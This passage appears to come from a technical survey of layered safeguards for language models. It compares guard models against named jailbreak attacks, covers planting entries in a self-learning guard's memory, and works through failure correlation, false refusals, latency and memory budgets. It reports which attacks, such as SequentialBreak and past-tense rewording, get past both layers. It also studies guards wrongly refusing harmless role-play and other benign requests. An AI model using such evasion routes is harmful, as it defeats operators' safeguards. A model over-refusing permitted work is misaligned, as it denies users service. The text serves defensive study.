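| Self-improving attacker (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 32.8 → 20.7 | 2.5 → 3.8 | 53.4 → 39.9 | 4.5 → 9.4 |

The frozen figures measure performance on unseen attacks. On chat requests, they are much better than Llama Guard 3's for five of the six attacks. For example, Llama Guard 3 passed 45.0% of the altered-character attacks, compared with 15.0% for the frozen guard. On persuasion, the rates were nearly the same, at 46.9% and 46.6%. Persuasive requests read like ordinary ones, so their form may have little in common with the other attacks in the guard's memory.

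By the end of the stream the attack is no longer unseen, and the updates can also increase false refusals. Suppose an agent service receives 1,000 tasks, of which 10 are harmful and use persuasion. Based on the table, the updated guard would block about 4 more of the harmful tasks and about 118 more of the harmless ones. That might be justified for an agent that can move money, but not for one that books meeting rooms. The tradeoff is better for chat, especially against altered characters, where false refusals didn't rise.

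The results would probably be somewhat worse in production, because Choi and colleagues supplied the harmless half of each pair in the stream, while a real service would have to write its own whenever it met a new attack. The system also needs a way to identify wrong decisions. They used a second language model, and replacing it with perfect labels changed the final F1 scores on chat requests by at most 1.6 points.

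Chang and colleagues' GuardrailAgent keeps larger stores with simpler contents. They hold about 2,400 known attack prompts, summaries of 30 papers on attacks, and about 900 harmful answers. Language model agents compare each request with the prompts and summaries, and each answer with the stored answers. When a request passes the first check but the answer fails the second, the system adds the request to the stored prompts.

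With ChatGLM3-6B as the answering model, GuardrailAgent caught 93.1% of attacks from the request alone, compared with 67.6% for Llama Guard 4. This isn't a held-out result, because GuardrailAgent's stored papers include those that introduced several of the tested attacks, and its stored prompts include some generated by PAIR and other tested attacks. The closest thing to a held-out test is a run in which GuardrailAgent started with no outside material and learned only from its own feedback. Its catch rate on requests rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. The rate rose fastest for fixed templates and stayed much lower for PAIR and TAP, which word every prompt differently.

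This kind of feedback is limited because the system can learn only from attacks that its answer check catches. In a test on attacks that had produced harmful answers, the answer check caught 15.9% of those that had got past the request check. A service that relies on this feedback also needs user reports or regular human review of samples to find the attacks that the answer check misses.

GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Chang and colleagues print two of these false alarms, and both are role-play requests, one for a software engineer who mentors interns and one for a travel guide in Rome. Only 100 of the 1,000 prompts were role play, so if all 16 false alarms were role play, the false refusal rate on such requests would be 16%. The two printed prompts matched stored "attacks" that were themselves role-play prompts for a coding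 tutor and an itinerary planner, taken from a public collection of jailbreak prompts. Chang and colleagues attribute the errors to conservative matching, but the more obvious cause is that the store contained harmless prompts. Checking collected prompts before adding them would probably remove some of the false alarms.

### Controlling what the guard learns

An attacker can manipulate what a guard learns from live traffic. Choi and colleagues planted false entries in their guard's memory to make it refuse harmless requests. The false refusal rate rose from 10.8% to 15.4% when the planted entries went through the normal learning process at a rate of 20%, and to 32.1% when the attacker could write to the memory directly. Entries meant to make the guard accept harmful requests had almost no effect. Giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight in the memory search brought the false refusal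 rate back to 10.8%.

Retraining on live traffic carries the same kind of risk, but the damage is harder to undo. An engineer can read and delete a bad memory entry, but reversing a bad weight update means restoring an earlier version of the guard and losing whatever it has learned since. In either case, new material should go through the same checks as a policy change before it affects live decisions.

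Once a repair has added examples from a template family to the guard's training data or memory, testing on that family can only show whether the repair worked. The builder needs another family to estimate how the guard will do against new attacks. It makes sense to keep at least one family out of all repairs, and to replace it when engineers have looked at its failures so often that they have begun to tune the guard to them.

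## Estimating the combined miss and false refusal rates

Testing the two layers separately gives two miss rates: how often the safety-tuned model answers a harmful request, and how often the guard passes one. Multiplying them gives the residual attack success rate (ASR) only if the guard is just as likely to miss a request that the model answers as one that the model refuses. In that case, if the model answers 20% of harmful requests and the guard misses 10%, the residual ASR is 2%.

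The independence assumption matters even more with many layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the layers always fail on the same cases.

### The identity for two layers

Let $p_1$ be the share of harmful requests that the model answers, $p_2$ the share that the guard misses, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two kinds of failure. The share on which both fail is

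$$\text{residual ASR} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation. For two yes-or-no events, the covariance is the rate at which both happen minus the product of their separate rates. The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$.

With $p_1 = 0.20$ and $p_2 = 0.10$, the product is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12. A correlation of 0.4 therefore gives $0.02 + 0.4 \times 0.12 = 0.068$, or 6.8%. For 1,000 harmful requests:

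| Correlation $\rho$ | Harmful answers that reach the user | Guard's miss rate on requests the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 44 | 22% |
| 0.4 | 68 | 34% |
| 0.67 (the maximum) | 100 | 50% |

The residual ASR can't exceed 10%, because the guard misses only 100 requests. This limit also keeps $\rho$ below 1 when the two miss rates differ, so a correlation of 0.6 is close to the worst case for this pair but might not be for another.

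The last column is probably the most useful for a builder, who can measure it on saved harmful answers from the unguarded model without calculating any correlation. Multiplying it by $p_1$ gives the residual ASR.

Karne's results, described earlier, give an empirical value of $\rho$. Gemma answered 71 of his 647 direct requests (11%), and Llama Guard 3 missed about 144 (22%). If these failures were independent, both models would fail on 2.4% of requests. Both failed on about 46 (7.1%), so $\rho$ is about 0.36.

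With indirect wording, the correlation was slightly lower, at about 0.31, but the guard was far less useful because it missed most of the requests, whether or not the model answered them. It would have reduced the share of requests answered from 52.6% to only about 50.4%.

### Seven safeguards around one model

The identity applies only when both layers face the same prompts, but an attacker who knows about a guard will change the wording to suit it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, therefore separate three questions:

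- **Same behaviours.** If an attacker works on each safeguard separately, do the same harmful goals get past both?
- **Same inputs.** Do two safeguards fail on exactly the same prompt? The identity describes this case.
- **Whole stack.** How often does an attacker succeed against the assembled system?

The study tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, which has weak safety training, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. The tests used 100 harmful goals and three independent runs. One safeguard was an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checked both requests and answers. The others were two activation probes, two filters for statistically unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a wrapper that sends the model several slightly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority response.

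The main attack was a genetic search, which builds prompts by recombining stock framing sentences and keeps the ones that work best. It succeeded on Vicuna 74% of the time with no safeguard. The guard reduced this to 3%, and the wrapper reduced it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

The guard did much worse against a different attacker, a language model that reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt. This attacker succeeded 19% of the time with the guard in place, even though it tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the guard recognising the stock framing sentences as a jailbreak attempt but classifying the rewritten requests as harmless.

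They add that the guard is still useful because 81% of these attempts failed, but this seems too generous, since 78% failed without a guard. The attacker succeeded in 67 of 300 attempts on the unguarded model and 58 of 300 with the guard. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the guard, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts already found in the search against the unguarded model. Even so, the guard stopped very little from this attacker, although it stopped nearly everything from the other one.

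The system prompt had the opposite pattern. It did nothing against the genetic search but reduced the rewriting attacker's success rate from 22% to 7%. It might therefore combine well with the guard, but Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test the two together without other defenses.

To find out whether safeguards share weaknesses, the researchers compared which attack goals succeeded against each one. Some goals are easier to achieve whatever the defence, so they first ran the genetic search twice against the undefended model as a baseline. The results of those two runs had a correlation of about 0.62 across goals. The 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. None of these pairs failed together measurably more often than the undefended model did across its two runs.

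The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the particular pairing of safeguards caused their failures to overlap. This doesn't mean that the safeguards fail independently, which would require correlations near zero. Accounting for how easy each goal was to achieve on the undefended model removed 71% of the association. Pairs that included the guard had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, mainly because the guard blocked nearly everything in this attack, which left few failures to correlate.

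All seven safeguards judged the same 800 attack prompts on Vicuna. Two of them blocked none, so both missed the same prompts. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed without it.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Vicuna with every safeguard except the guard in place, the six remaining safeguards let through 57% of attacks. That was more than the 47% predicted from separate tests, which was the share of goals that got past all six. None of the four pairs of safeguards they attacked did better than its stronger member alone. All seven safeguards together let through 2%, compared with 3% for the guard alone, a difference too small to be meaningful.

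### What this means for a model and one guard

None of the four pairs included the guard, so their disappointing results don't show that a guard adds little to a safety-tuned model. The test of the guard alone is more relevant, because the model behind it had its own safety training. On Llama-2, the genetic search succeeded in 14.7% of attempts without the guard and 1.3% with it.

The unguarded rate is probably too low. Prompts found by searching against the wrapper succeeded 42% of the time on the same unguarded model, so the original search had not found the best prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed report the rewriting attacker's results only for Vicuna, so their results don't show how well Llama-2 and the guard would do together against it.

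The shared prompts also allow a rough estimate of the correlation between Vicuna's failures and the guard's. The guard let through 14 of the 800 prompts, and about 11 of those produced harmful answers. That proportion is close to the 74% for all 800 prompts, so the correlation is close to zero, much lower than in Karne's test. But 14 misses are too few for a reliable estimate. The search had also already adapted most of these prompts to defeat the model, whereas the requests in Karne's test varied more in how likely the model was to answer them.

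A builder with no measurements should therefore probably assume a correlation of around 0.4 rather than zero. They should also test attacks on both layers together, since an attacker can search for wording that gets past both.

Estimating $\rho$ is hardest for a good safety-tuned model because it fails so rarely. On Llama-2, the genetic search succeeded on only about 15 of 100 goals, and the three estimates of agreement between repeated runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Reporting the counts, such as 3 missed out of 15, is therefore better than reporting a correlation that could change greatly in the next run.

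### Attacks that get past both layers

A single correlation also hides differences between attacks. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 defences separately on Vicuna, using 19 attacks and 342 harmful requests. One defence, Safety-Tuned, adds safety examples to the model's instruction training, and another, Meta's Prompt Guard, checks requests. Together they would make a simple hybrid stack, but the paper doesn't report results for the combination.

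The table gives ASRs in percent for six of the attacks. The last column gives the range of residual ASRs that the separate rates allow, assuming that both defences were tested on the same prompts and that safety training never made the model answer something it used to refuse.

| Attack | No defence | Safety training | Prompt Guard | Both (possible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 74 | 17 | 1 | 0–1 |
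| Nested instructions (ReNeLLM) | 47 | 31 | 3 | 0–3 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 68 | 26 | 37 | 0–26 |
| Random search | 67 | 36 | 58 | 0–36 |
| Past tense | 54 | 43 | 40 | 0–40 |
| Adaptive templates (LAA) | 72 | 61 | 69 | 30–61 |

On PAIR and ReNeLLM, the guard catches most of the attacks that safety training misses. Safety training does better on nested fiction and random search, but a quarter to a third of those attacks still succeed against it.

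Both layers do badly against the last two attacks. Putting requests in the past tense gets them past each layer about 40% of the time, so the combined miss rate could be from 0 to about 40%, depending on how much the layers' failures overlap. For LAA, the layers' miss rates are 61% and 69%. These add up to 130%, so at least 30% of the attacks would get past both layers.

These results may not apply to other versions of the same guard. Luo and Han tested Prompt Guard 2 against ReNeLLM and against an adaptive attack from the same original paper as LAA. The guard stopped the adaptive attack every time but made no useful difference against ReNeLLM, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found with the first version. The two studies ran the attacks differently, so the change of version may not fully explain the reversal. Retesting after an upgrade should still cover each attack separately, because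 the new version may miss attacks that the old one caught.

The exact rates are also uncertain because the judges disagreed. On the undefended model, estimates of PAIR's success rate from 19 judges ranged from 2% to 98%, and the 74% in the table matches their average. Small differences between rows or columns could easily come from the judging, but judging is less likely to explain the drop from 74% to 1%.

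### Adding more guards

Luo and Han tested combinations of 15 defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They used five attacks, chosen to represent different types from the 19 they had compared on undefended models. Their main measure is the percentage by which a defence reduces the attack success rate, averaged over attacks and models. When the guards checked answers, Llama Guard 3 reduced the rate by 67.0%, WildGuard by 70.8%, and both together by 83.7%.

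The average hides one large gap. These are the ASRs in percent on Vicuna, where a request counts as a success if any attempt within the query budget works:

| Attack | No guard | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive templates | 100 | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| Transferred suffixes (DSN) | 93 | 13 | 14 | 7 |
| Refusal suppression | 94 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Hidden in a series of prompts (SequentialBreak) | 100 | 97 | 65 | 56 |
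| Nested instructions (ReNeLLM) | 91 | 39 | 38 | 11 |

On ReNeLLM, Llama Guard and WildGuard each catch many of the requests that the other misses. On SequentialBreak, adding Llama Guard to WildGuard helps only a little, and more than half of the requests still get past both.

Two good guards can also miss the same few answers. On GPT-3.5, refusal suppression produced 412 harmful answers in 500 attempts. Going by the published rates, Llama Guard missed about 10 and WildGuard about 16. If their misses were independent, fewer than one answer would be expected to get past both, but about 9 did, which gives a correlation of about 0.7. Perhaps the judge counted these answers as harmful although neither guard's policy forbids them. If so, a third guard with a similar policy wouldn't help.

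Luo and Han recommend three combinations. In the table, "response quality" is the relative change in Luo and Han's preference-based score for answers to harmless requests. The delay is the average time added to a response from an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Priority | Checks on the request | Checks on the answer | Average ASR reduction | Response quality | Size of defence models | Added delay |
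|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard, plus a safety reminder in the prompt | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 s |
| Utility | Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
| Efficiency | Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard | None | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None (−0.02 s) |

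The efficient combination looks like the best starting point for a small team. It reduces the attack success rate slightly more than Llama Guard and WildGuard do on answers, with less than half the parameters.

A builder can't assume that guards at one stage will catch what guards at another miss. When the utility combination was tested on Vicuna, SequentialBreak had an ASR of 19% against the request guards alone and 56% against the answer guards alone. Its ASR against all four guards together was 20%, so the answer guards seem to have added nothing. ReNeLLM's ASR was 48% against the request guards alone and 11% against the answer guards alone, but only 4% against all four.

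Luo and Han then tried the three combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two small models from a newer generation, with 200 harmful requests from a different collection. They also counted false refusals on 250 XSTest requests that are harmless but resemble harmful ones. Without the added defences, neither model refused any of the harmless requests.

| Combination | GPT-5.4-mini: ASR reduction | GPT-5.4-mini: false refusals | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: ASR reduction | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: false refusals |
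|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 100.0% | 7.6% | 96.3% | 8.0% |
| Utility | 92.3% | 8.0% | 96.1% | 7.2% |
| Efficiency | 90.4% | 1.2% | 84.8% | 1.2% |

The combinations still work on the newer models, but the average reduction can be misleading. On GPT-5.4-mini, the average reduction is 92.3% for the utility combination and 90.4% for the efficiency combination. Across five attacks on 200 requests each, however, the utility combination let through 3 requests and the efficiency combination let through 44, nearly all from ReNeLLM. The averages are close because every attack has equal weight, including one that succeeded on only 4 of 200 requests with no defence. A builder should look at the residual ASR for each attack instead.

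Luo and Han left out safety training because most builders can't change it. Their results therefore show what guards add to several finished models, but not how that would change if the same model had better or worse safety training. Their closest test was the safety reminder in the prompt, which reduced the ASR by 18.1% on its own. Adding it to Llama Guard and WildGuard left the average reduction at 83.7%, while adding it to the utility combination raised the reduction from 94.6% to 96.7%. Making the answering model more cautious doesn't necessarily lower the remaining ASR, because the guards may already catch the attacks it would stop.

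### How false refusals add up

The stack's false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that at least one layer stops. If the model refuses a share $f_1$, the guard blocks a share $f_2$, and both stop a share $f_{12}$, the total is

$$f_{\text{stack}} = f_1 + f_2 - f_{12}$$

Suppose the model refuses 4% of harmless requests and the guard blocks 5%. The combined false refusal rate is 9% if they never stop the same request, 8.8% if they act independently, and 5% if the guard blocks everything the model refuses. Correlated errors therefore lower the combined false refusal rate, but they raise the residual ASR. A guard that differs more from the model may catch more of the model's harmful answers, but it may also block more harmless requests that the model would have answered.

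Alotaibi and Ahmed found such an overlap among their seven safeguards. When they tested each one separately on Vicuna with 100 harmless requests, 60 were stopped by at least one safeguard. If the safeguards' decisions had been independent, that number would have been about 81. But the combined stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had stopped on its own. On 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench, another test set of requests that look harmful, the stack refused 398.

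The extra 23 refusals came from interactions between safeguards. The system prompt changes the instructions the model sees, and the wrapper changes the text of the request, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. A guard that only passes or blocks text changes neither, so it can't add refusals this way. The formula is therefore exact for a two-layer stack, provided the builder measures both layers on the same requests with the same settings.

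The guard still added many false refusals in the same test, raising Vicuna's rate from 8% to 26% on the 100 harmless requests and from 16% to 35% on OR-Bench. Llama-2 alone refused 50% of the harmless requests and 88% on OR-Bench, so a builder using it should probably look for a better safety-tuned model before worrying about the guard. The rates should be far lower on ordinary traffic.

Which stack looks better can also depend on how false refusals are measured. In Luo and Han's test on the newer models, the efficiency combination wrongly refused the fewest XSTest requests but had the largest drop in response quality on general instructions. A builder who used only one of these measures could easily choose the wrong stack for the service.

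### False blocks for each harmful answer stopped

Even a low false refusal rate can produce many false refusals, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. If the guard wrongly blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, it adds 9,990 false refusals, assuming for simplicity that the model would have answered all of the blocked requests.

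The model alone would refuse 800 of the 1,000 harmful requests and answer the other 200. With the earlier miss rate of 10% for the guard and a correlation of 0.4 between the two systems' failures, adding the guard reduces the number of harmful answers from 200 to 68. That is about 76 false blocks for each of the 132 extra harmful answers stopped. The ratio would be about 56 with independent failures and 100 with the greatest possible overlap. It is only about 11 when calculated over all 900 harmful requests the guard flags, because most of those are requests the model would have refused anyway.

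In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful and $f$ is the share of harmless requests that only the guard stops, then

$$\text{false blocks per extra harmful answer stopped} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,f}{\pi\,(p_1 - \text{residual ASR})}$$

Better safety training raises the number of false blocks for each harmful answer the guard stops, because the model gives fewer harmful answers. If the model answered only 20 of the 1,000 harmful requests and the guard caught half of those answers, there would be 999 false blocks for each answer caught. With the rates Jiang and Pan measured for role play on LLaMA-2-7B, there would be about 44.

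The share of harmful requests matters even more, and it can vary greatly between customers. If half of one customer's requests were harmful, the guard in the worked example would stop about 13 extra harmful answers for each false block. A provider that hosts customers' fine-tuned models could reasonably use a stricter threshold for an account with signs of abuse than for other accounts.

The service also has to measure the 1% on its own traffic. When Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their activation probes to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, it blocked 26% of the harmless requests in their benchmark. Uber's reported rate of under 1% in production suggests that a narrow service can achieve a low rate, but another service can't assume it will get the same result.

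Whether 76 false blocks for each harmful answer stopped are too many depends on how serious the harm is. A blocked user can often rephrase the question, while a single answer that helps someone build a weapon could do far more damage. The builder should also calculate the ratio of extra false blocks to extra harmful answers stopped for each change of threshold. Suppose a higher threshold reduced false blocks from 1% to 0.2% and the guard still stopped 100 of the 132 harmful answers. The average would fall from 76 false blocks to 20. Going back to the lower threshold would stop 32 more harmful answers but add 7,992 false blocks, or about 250 for each extra harmful answer stopped.

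## Budgeting memory and delay

A guard model runs on every request, including harmless ones. *BELLS-O* points out that benchmarks of guards often leave out cost and latency, so a builder usually has to calculate both. The *extra delay* is the average response time with the guard minus the average without it, for the same requests on the same hardware. The *GPU memory overhead* is the additional graphics-processor (GPU) memory the guard uses while the service is running.

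### Expected response time

Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the time for the request check, $c_{\text{out}}$ the time for the answer check, $G$ the time the model takes to write an answer, and $b$ the share of requests that the request check blocks. If the checks run one after the other, the expected time is

$$E[T] = c_{\text{in}} + (1-b)(G + c_{\text{out}})$$

Subtracting $G$ gives the extra delay:

$$\text{extra delay} = c_{\text{in}} + (1-b)\,c_{\text{out}} - b\,G$$

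Suppose the guard takes 0.05 seconds to check a request and another 0.05 seconds to check the answer, which the model takes 4 seconds to write. A harmless request that passes both checks takes 4.10 seconds. If the guard blocks 90% of harmful requests before the model answers, harmful requests take an average of 0.46 seconds. In this example, the guard saves time on any group of requests if it blocks more than about 2.5% of them before the model answers. The answer check can't save time this way because it runs after the model has written the answer.

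The average can also make a bad guard look fast. If this guard wrongly blocked 5% of harmless requests, the average time for harmless requests would fall from 4.00 to 3.90 seconds, even though everyone who received an answer would have waited longer. A builder should report the delay for released answers separately.

The check time should end when the application has a label it can act on, even if the guard is still writing an explanation. Guards that have to reason before they give a label take much longer, which is probably why the largest of Luo and Han's combinations added over 2 seconds. *Protect* compared open models on one H100, with at most two tokens of output each. The models' fastest responses took about the same time, but their slowest differed more, so a builder needs to look at slow cases as well as the average.

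### Llama Guard's effect on harmful and harmless requests

Jiang and Pan timed their defences on harmful requests in the refusal-suppression template and on harmless maths questions:

| System | Maths question (s) | Harmful request (s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 3.52 | 3.38 | 26.3 |
| The same, with their own request classifier | 3.52 | 0.08 | 52.6 |
| Booster | 3.65 | 4.29 | 26.3 |
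| Booster + Llama Guard | 3.68 | 2.05 | 52.6 |
| MetaDefense | 3.67 | 0.56 | 26.3 |

Adding Llama Guard to Booster cut the time for a harmful request from 4.29 seconds to 2.05 and added 0.03 seconds to a maths question. The formula gives a rough estimate of $b$, the share of harmful requests that the guard blocked before the model answered. If the two checks took 0.015 seconds each, then $2.05 = 0.015 + (1-b)(4.29 + 0.015)$, so $b$ is about 53%. Raising the check time to 0.08 seconds raises the estimate only to 55%. Both estimates assume that the blocked requests would otherwise have taken as long as the rest.

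The request classifier blocked over 99% of these attacks, so the harmful requests took almost no time. An appendix also times a classifier that reads only finished answers. It caught nearly all the attacks too, but a request took 4.33 seconds because the model had to write the answer first. The appendix doesn't specify the type of request, but these were probably the same harmful requests, since MetaDefense's time is 0.56 seconds in both tables.

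The added delay of 0.03 seconds for a harmless question is probably too low to use in a budget. The request classifier took up to 0.08 seconds for one check but added no measurable time to maths questions, so small differences between the maths times may be noise. The classifier that reads answers seems to have added almost a second to the untreated model's 3.38 seconds.

The uncertainty affects how much harmful traffic a service needs before a guard saves time overall. If the guard saves 2.24 seconds per harmful request and adds 0.03 seconds per harmless one, it saves time when more than 1.3% of requests are harmful. If it adds 0.16 seconds per harmless request, the threshold is 6.7%. Harmful requests probably make up less than 1.3% of traffic at most services, so the guard would add time on average.

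The time a guard saves also depends on how long the answering model takes to respond to harmful requests. With RepNoise or Vaccine, the model took over 7 seconds, about twice as long as with no added training, perhaps because its answers were longer. A guard that blocked half of those requests would save more time than it did with Booster, even if it were no better at detecting harm.

### Time to first token

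In a chat, users notice the delay before the first words, called the *time to first token*, more than the delay before the last ones. A request check adds $c_{\text{in}}$ to the time to first token, unless the check runs while the model starts writing. Holding the whole answer for checking adds almost the entire generation time to it.

*SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for three ways of checking an answer. Let $N$ be the number of tokens in the answer, $M$ the number of pieces the guard checks, $D$ the time per check, and $v$ the model's speed in tokens per second. Writing the answer takes $N/v$ seconds, and the total time is

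$$T_{\text{after}} = \frac{N}{v} + D \qquad T_{\text{pause}} = \frac{N}{v} + MD \qquad T_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{N}{v} + (M-1)\max\left(0,\; D - \frac{N/M}{v}\right) + D$$

In the first arrangement, the guard reads the finished answer. In the second, the model pauses after each piece of the answer until the guard has checked it. In the third, the guard checks one piece while the model writes the next, and causes a delay only if it is slower than the model.

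The average answer in *SentGuard*'s analysis has 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. The table applies these numbers to a model that writes 40 tokens per second. It leaves out the request check and the time the model takes to read the prompt.

| Arrangement | First words appear (s) | Answer complete (s) |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.03 | 4.00 |
| Check the finished answer | 4.04 | 4.04 |
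| Pause for each piece | 0.29 | 4.58 |
| Check while writing the next piece | 0.29 | 4.04 |

Checking the finished answer adds less than 1% to the total time, but the user looks at an empty screen for 4 seconds. Checking pieces while the model writes is much better for a chat, although the guard has to judge them with less context. The guard would start to slow this model down only if the model wrote more than about 278 tokens per second, finishing each piece in less than 36 milliseconds.

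These times come from replaying saved answers, not from a live service with other users. They also assume that all pieces are the same length and that each check takes the same time, although the guard has more text to read in later checks.

A guard that checks every token has to be much faster. *Predict, Don't React* divides the guard's time per decision by the model's time per token. If the ratio is below 1, the decision arrives before the next token is due. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that takes 23.7 milliseconds per token when checking 64 answers at once on an H100. For a model that writes 40 tokens per second, the ratio is 0.95, so the guard just keeps up. At 50 tokens per second, the ratio is 1.19, and the guard would slow the text to about 42 tokens per second.

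*HaloGuard 2.0* also reports a time of 0.37 milliseconds per token per answer, which is the 23.7 milliseconds divided by 64. That figure helps calculate how many GPUs to buy, but each user still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds for a decision.

### Why the memory doubled, and when it won't

Most of a guard's memory holds its weights:

$$\text{weight memory} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

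A parameter takes 4 bytes in 32-bit precision, 2 bytes in 16-bit and 1 byte in 8-bit. LLaMA-2-7B has just under 7 billion parameters, so its weights need about 27 GB in 32-bit and 13.5 GB in 16-bit. Jiang and Pan report 26.3 GB, which strongly suggests 32-bit weights, though they don't give the precision in their appendix on training details. The difference from 27 GB probably comes from how they counted gigabytes.

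The total doubled to 52.6 GB because the guard was as large as the answering model. The appendix lists GPUs with 40 GB each, so the two models would not fit together on one of them. In 16-bit precision they would need about 27 GB and would fit. The doubling is therefore real for this experiment, but a builder with a larger model and ordinary 16-bit weights would see a much smaller relative increase:

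| Answering model | Guard | Model weights (GB) | Guard weights (GB) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 16-bit | 7B, 16-bit | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 70B, 16-bit | 8B, 16-bit | 140 | 16 | 11% |
| 70B, 16-bit | 1B, 16-bit | 140 | 2 | 1.4% |
| 70B, 4-bit | 8B, 16-bit | 35 | 16 | 46% |

As the last row shows, compressing the answering model saves a lot of memory but makes an uncompressed guard a larger share of the total. A guard that plugs into the answering model can be smaller still. *PGuard* (2026) reports weights of 0.03 to 0.41 GiB per GPU for one such guard.

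GPU memory also comes in fixed sizes. A 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision fits on two 80 GB cards with 20 GB left over. Adding an 8-billion-parameter guard would leave 4 GB for everything else, which is too little for a busy service. The guard could therefore require buying a third card, even though it increases the weights by only 11%. A 1-billion-parameter guard might fit on the existing two.

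The rest of the memory goes mainly to the *key-value cache*, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has already read. For a model built like Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, or roughly 0.5 GB for a text of 4,096 tokens. Each text being checked needs its own cache, except for a shared opening such as the policy, which the serving software can store once. Total cache size therefore grows with the number of simultaneous checks, while the weights stay the same size.

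### Measured memory and speed of Llama Guard

Shahin and Alsmadi (2026), in *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, ran five versions of Llama Guard on NVIDIA A30 GPUs, which have 24 GB of memory. OWASP is an organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks. The table adds the approximate memory that the weights should need at the stated precision:

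| Guard | Reported memory (GB) | Weights by calculation (GB) | Time per test (s) | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.94 | 2 | 0.165 | 76% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 4.85 | 16 | 0.168 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.89 | 16 | 0.173 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, 8-bit (INT8) | 2.45 | 8 | 0.422 | 28% |
| Llama Guard 3 11B Vision | 6.21 | 22 | 0.208 | 28% |

The reported memory figures are too low to use for budgeting. An 8-billion-parameter guard in 16-bit precision needs about 16 GB for its weights alone, but the reported figure is 4.89 GB. A builder who bought an 8 GB card based on the table would be unable to load the guard. The reported figures for the larger guards are all about 30% of the calculated size. One possible explanation is that the software may have split each model over several GPUs while the benchmark recorded the memory on only one.

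The timings are more plausible. The 1-billion-parameter guard was only 5% faster than the 8-billion-parameter one, which suggests that fixed overheads took up most of the time on these short, single requests. A smaller guard therefore saves memory but may not reduce delay much. The speed gap should widen on a busy server, where computation matters more.

The 8-bit guard used half as much memory as the 16-bit one but took 2.4 times as long. The software probably had to convert numbers between formats during each calculation, and other software might do this faster. One implementation is therefore too little evidence for Shahin and Alsmadi's conclusion that this kind of compression is a poor strategy for security. The 8-bit guard also flagged 28 attacks while the 16-bit one flagged 33, but this difference is too small to establish that compression made the guard less accurate.

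The test set contains 100 attack prompts, ten for each of ten security risks, and no separate set of harmless prompts. It shows which of these attacks a guard flagged under this set-up, but not how many harmless requests the guard would block. A guard that labelled everything "unsafe" would score 100%. Overblocking may partly explain the smallest guard's high score, since Young found that it blocked more than a third of harmless prompts. Llama 3.2 1B, a base model with no guard training, scored 73%, which is another reason to doubt that the test measures accuracy well.

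Shahin and Alsmadi also asked every model whether the prompt was "safe or not", without giving the guards a policy to apply. Some of the risks, such as loading unverified models or using too much compute, aren't in Llama Guard's usual policy. The detection rates are therefore a poor basis for choosing the 1-billion-parameter version over the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Batching and peak load

GPUs can process several texts together, which is called *batching*. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, going from 1 to 64 simultaneous answers raised the time per step only from 22.2 to 23.7 milliseconds. One guard can therefore serve many users at nearly the same speed, as long as there is enough memory for their caches.

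Batching doesn't remove the problem of peak load. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and the guard handles them one at a time, the average time per check is

$$c = \frac{s}{1-u}$$

where $s$ is the average time without a queue and $u$ is the share of the guard's capacity in use. If $s$ is 20 milliseconds, a check takes 40 milliseconds at half capacity and 200 milliseconds at 90%. A batched guard behaves better than this, but its queue also grows quickly near full capacity.

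Pal and colleagues tested Uber's guard on one accelerator at 5 to 50 queries per second. The median delay stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds, and the 90th percentile between 57 and 61. The accelerator was apparently still well below its limit at 50 queries per second. These checks were about seven times faster than Shahin and Alsmadi's, so the hardware and serving software can matter more than the choice between a small guard and a large one.

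### A budget for a million requests a day

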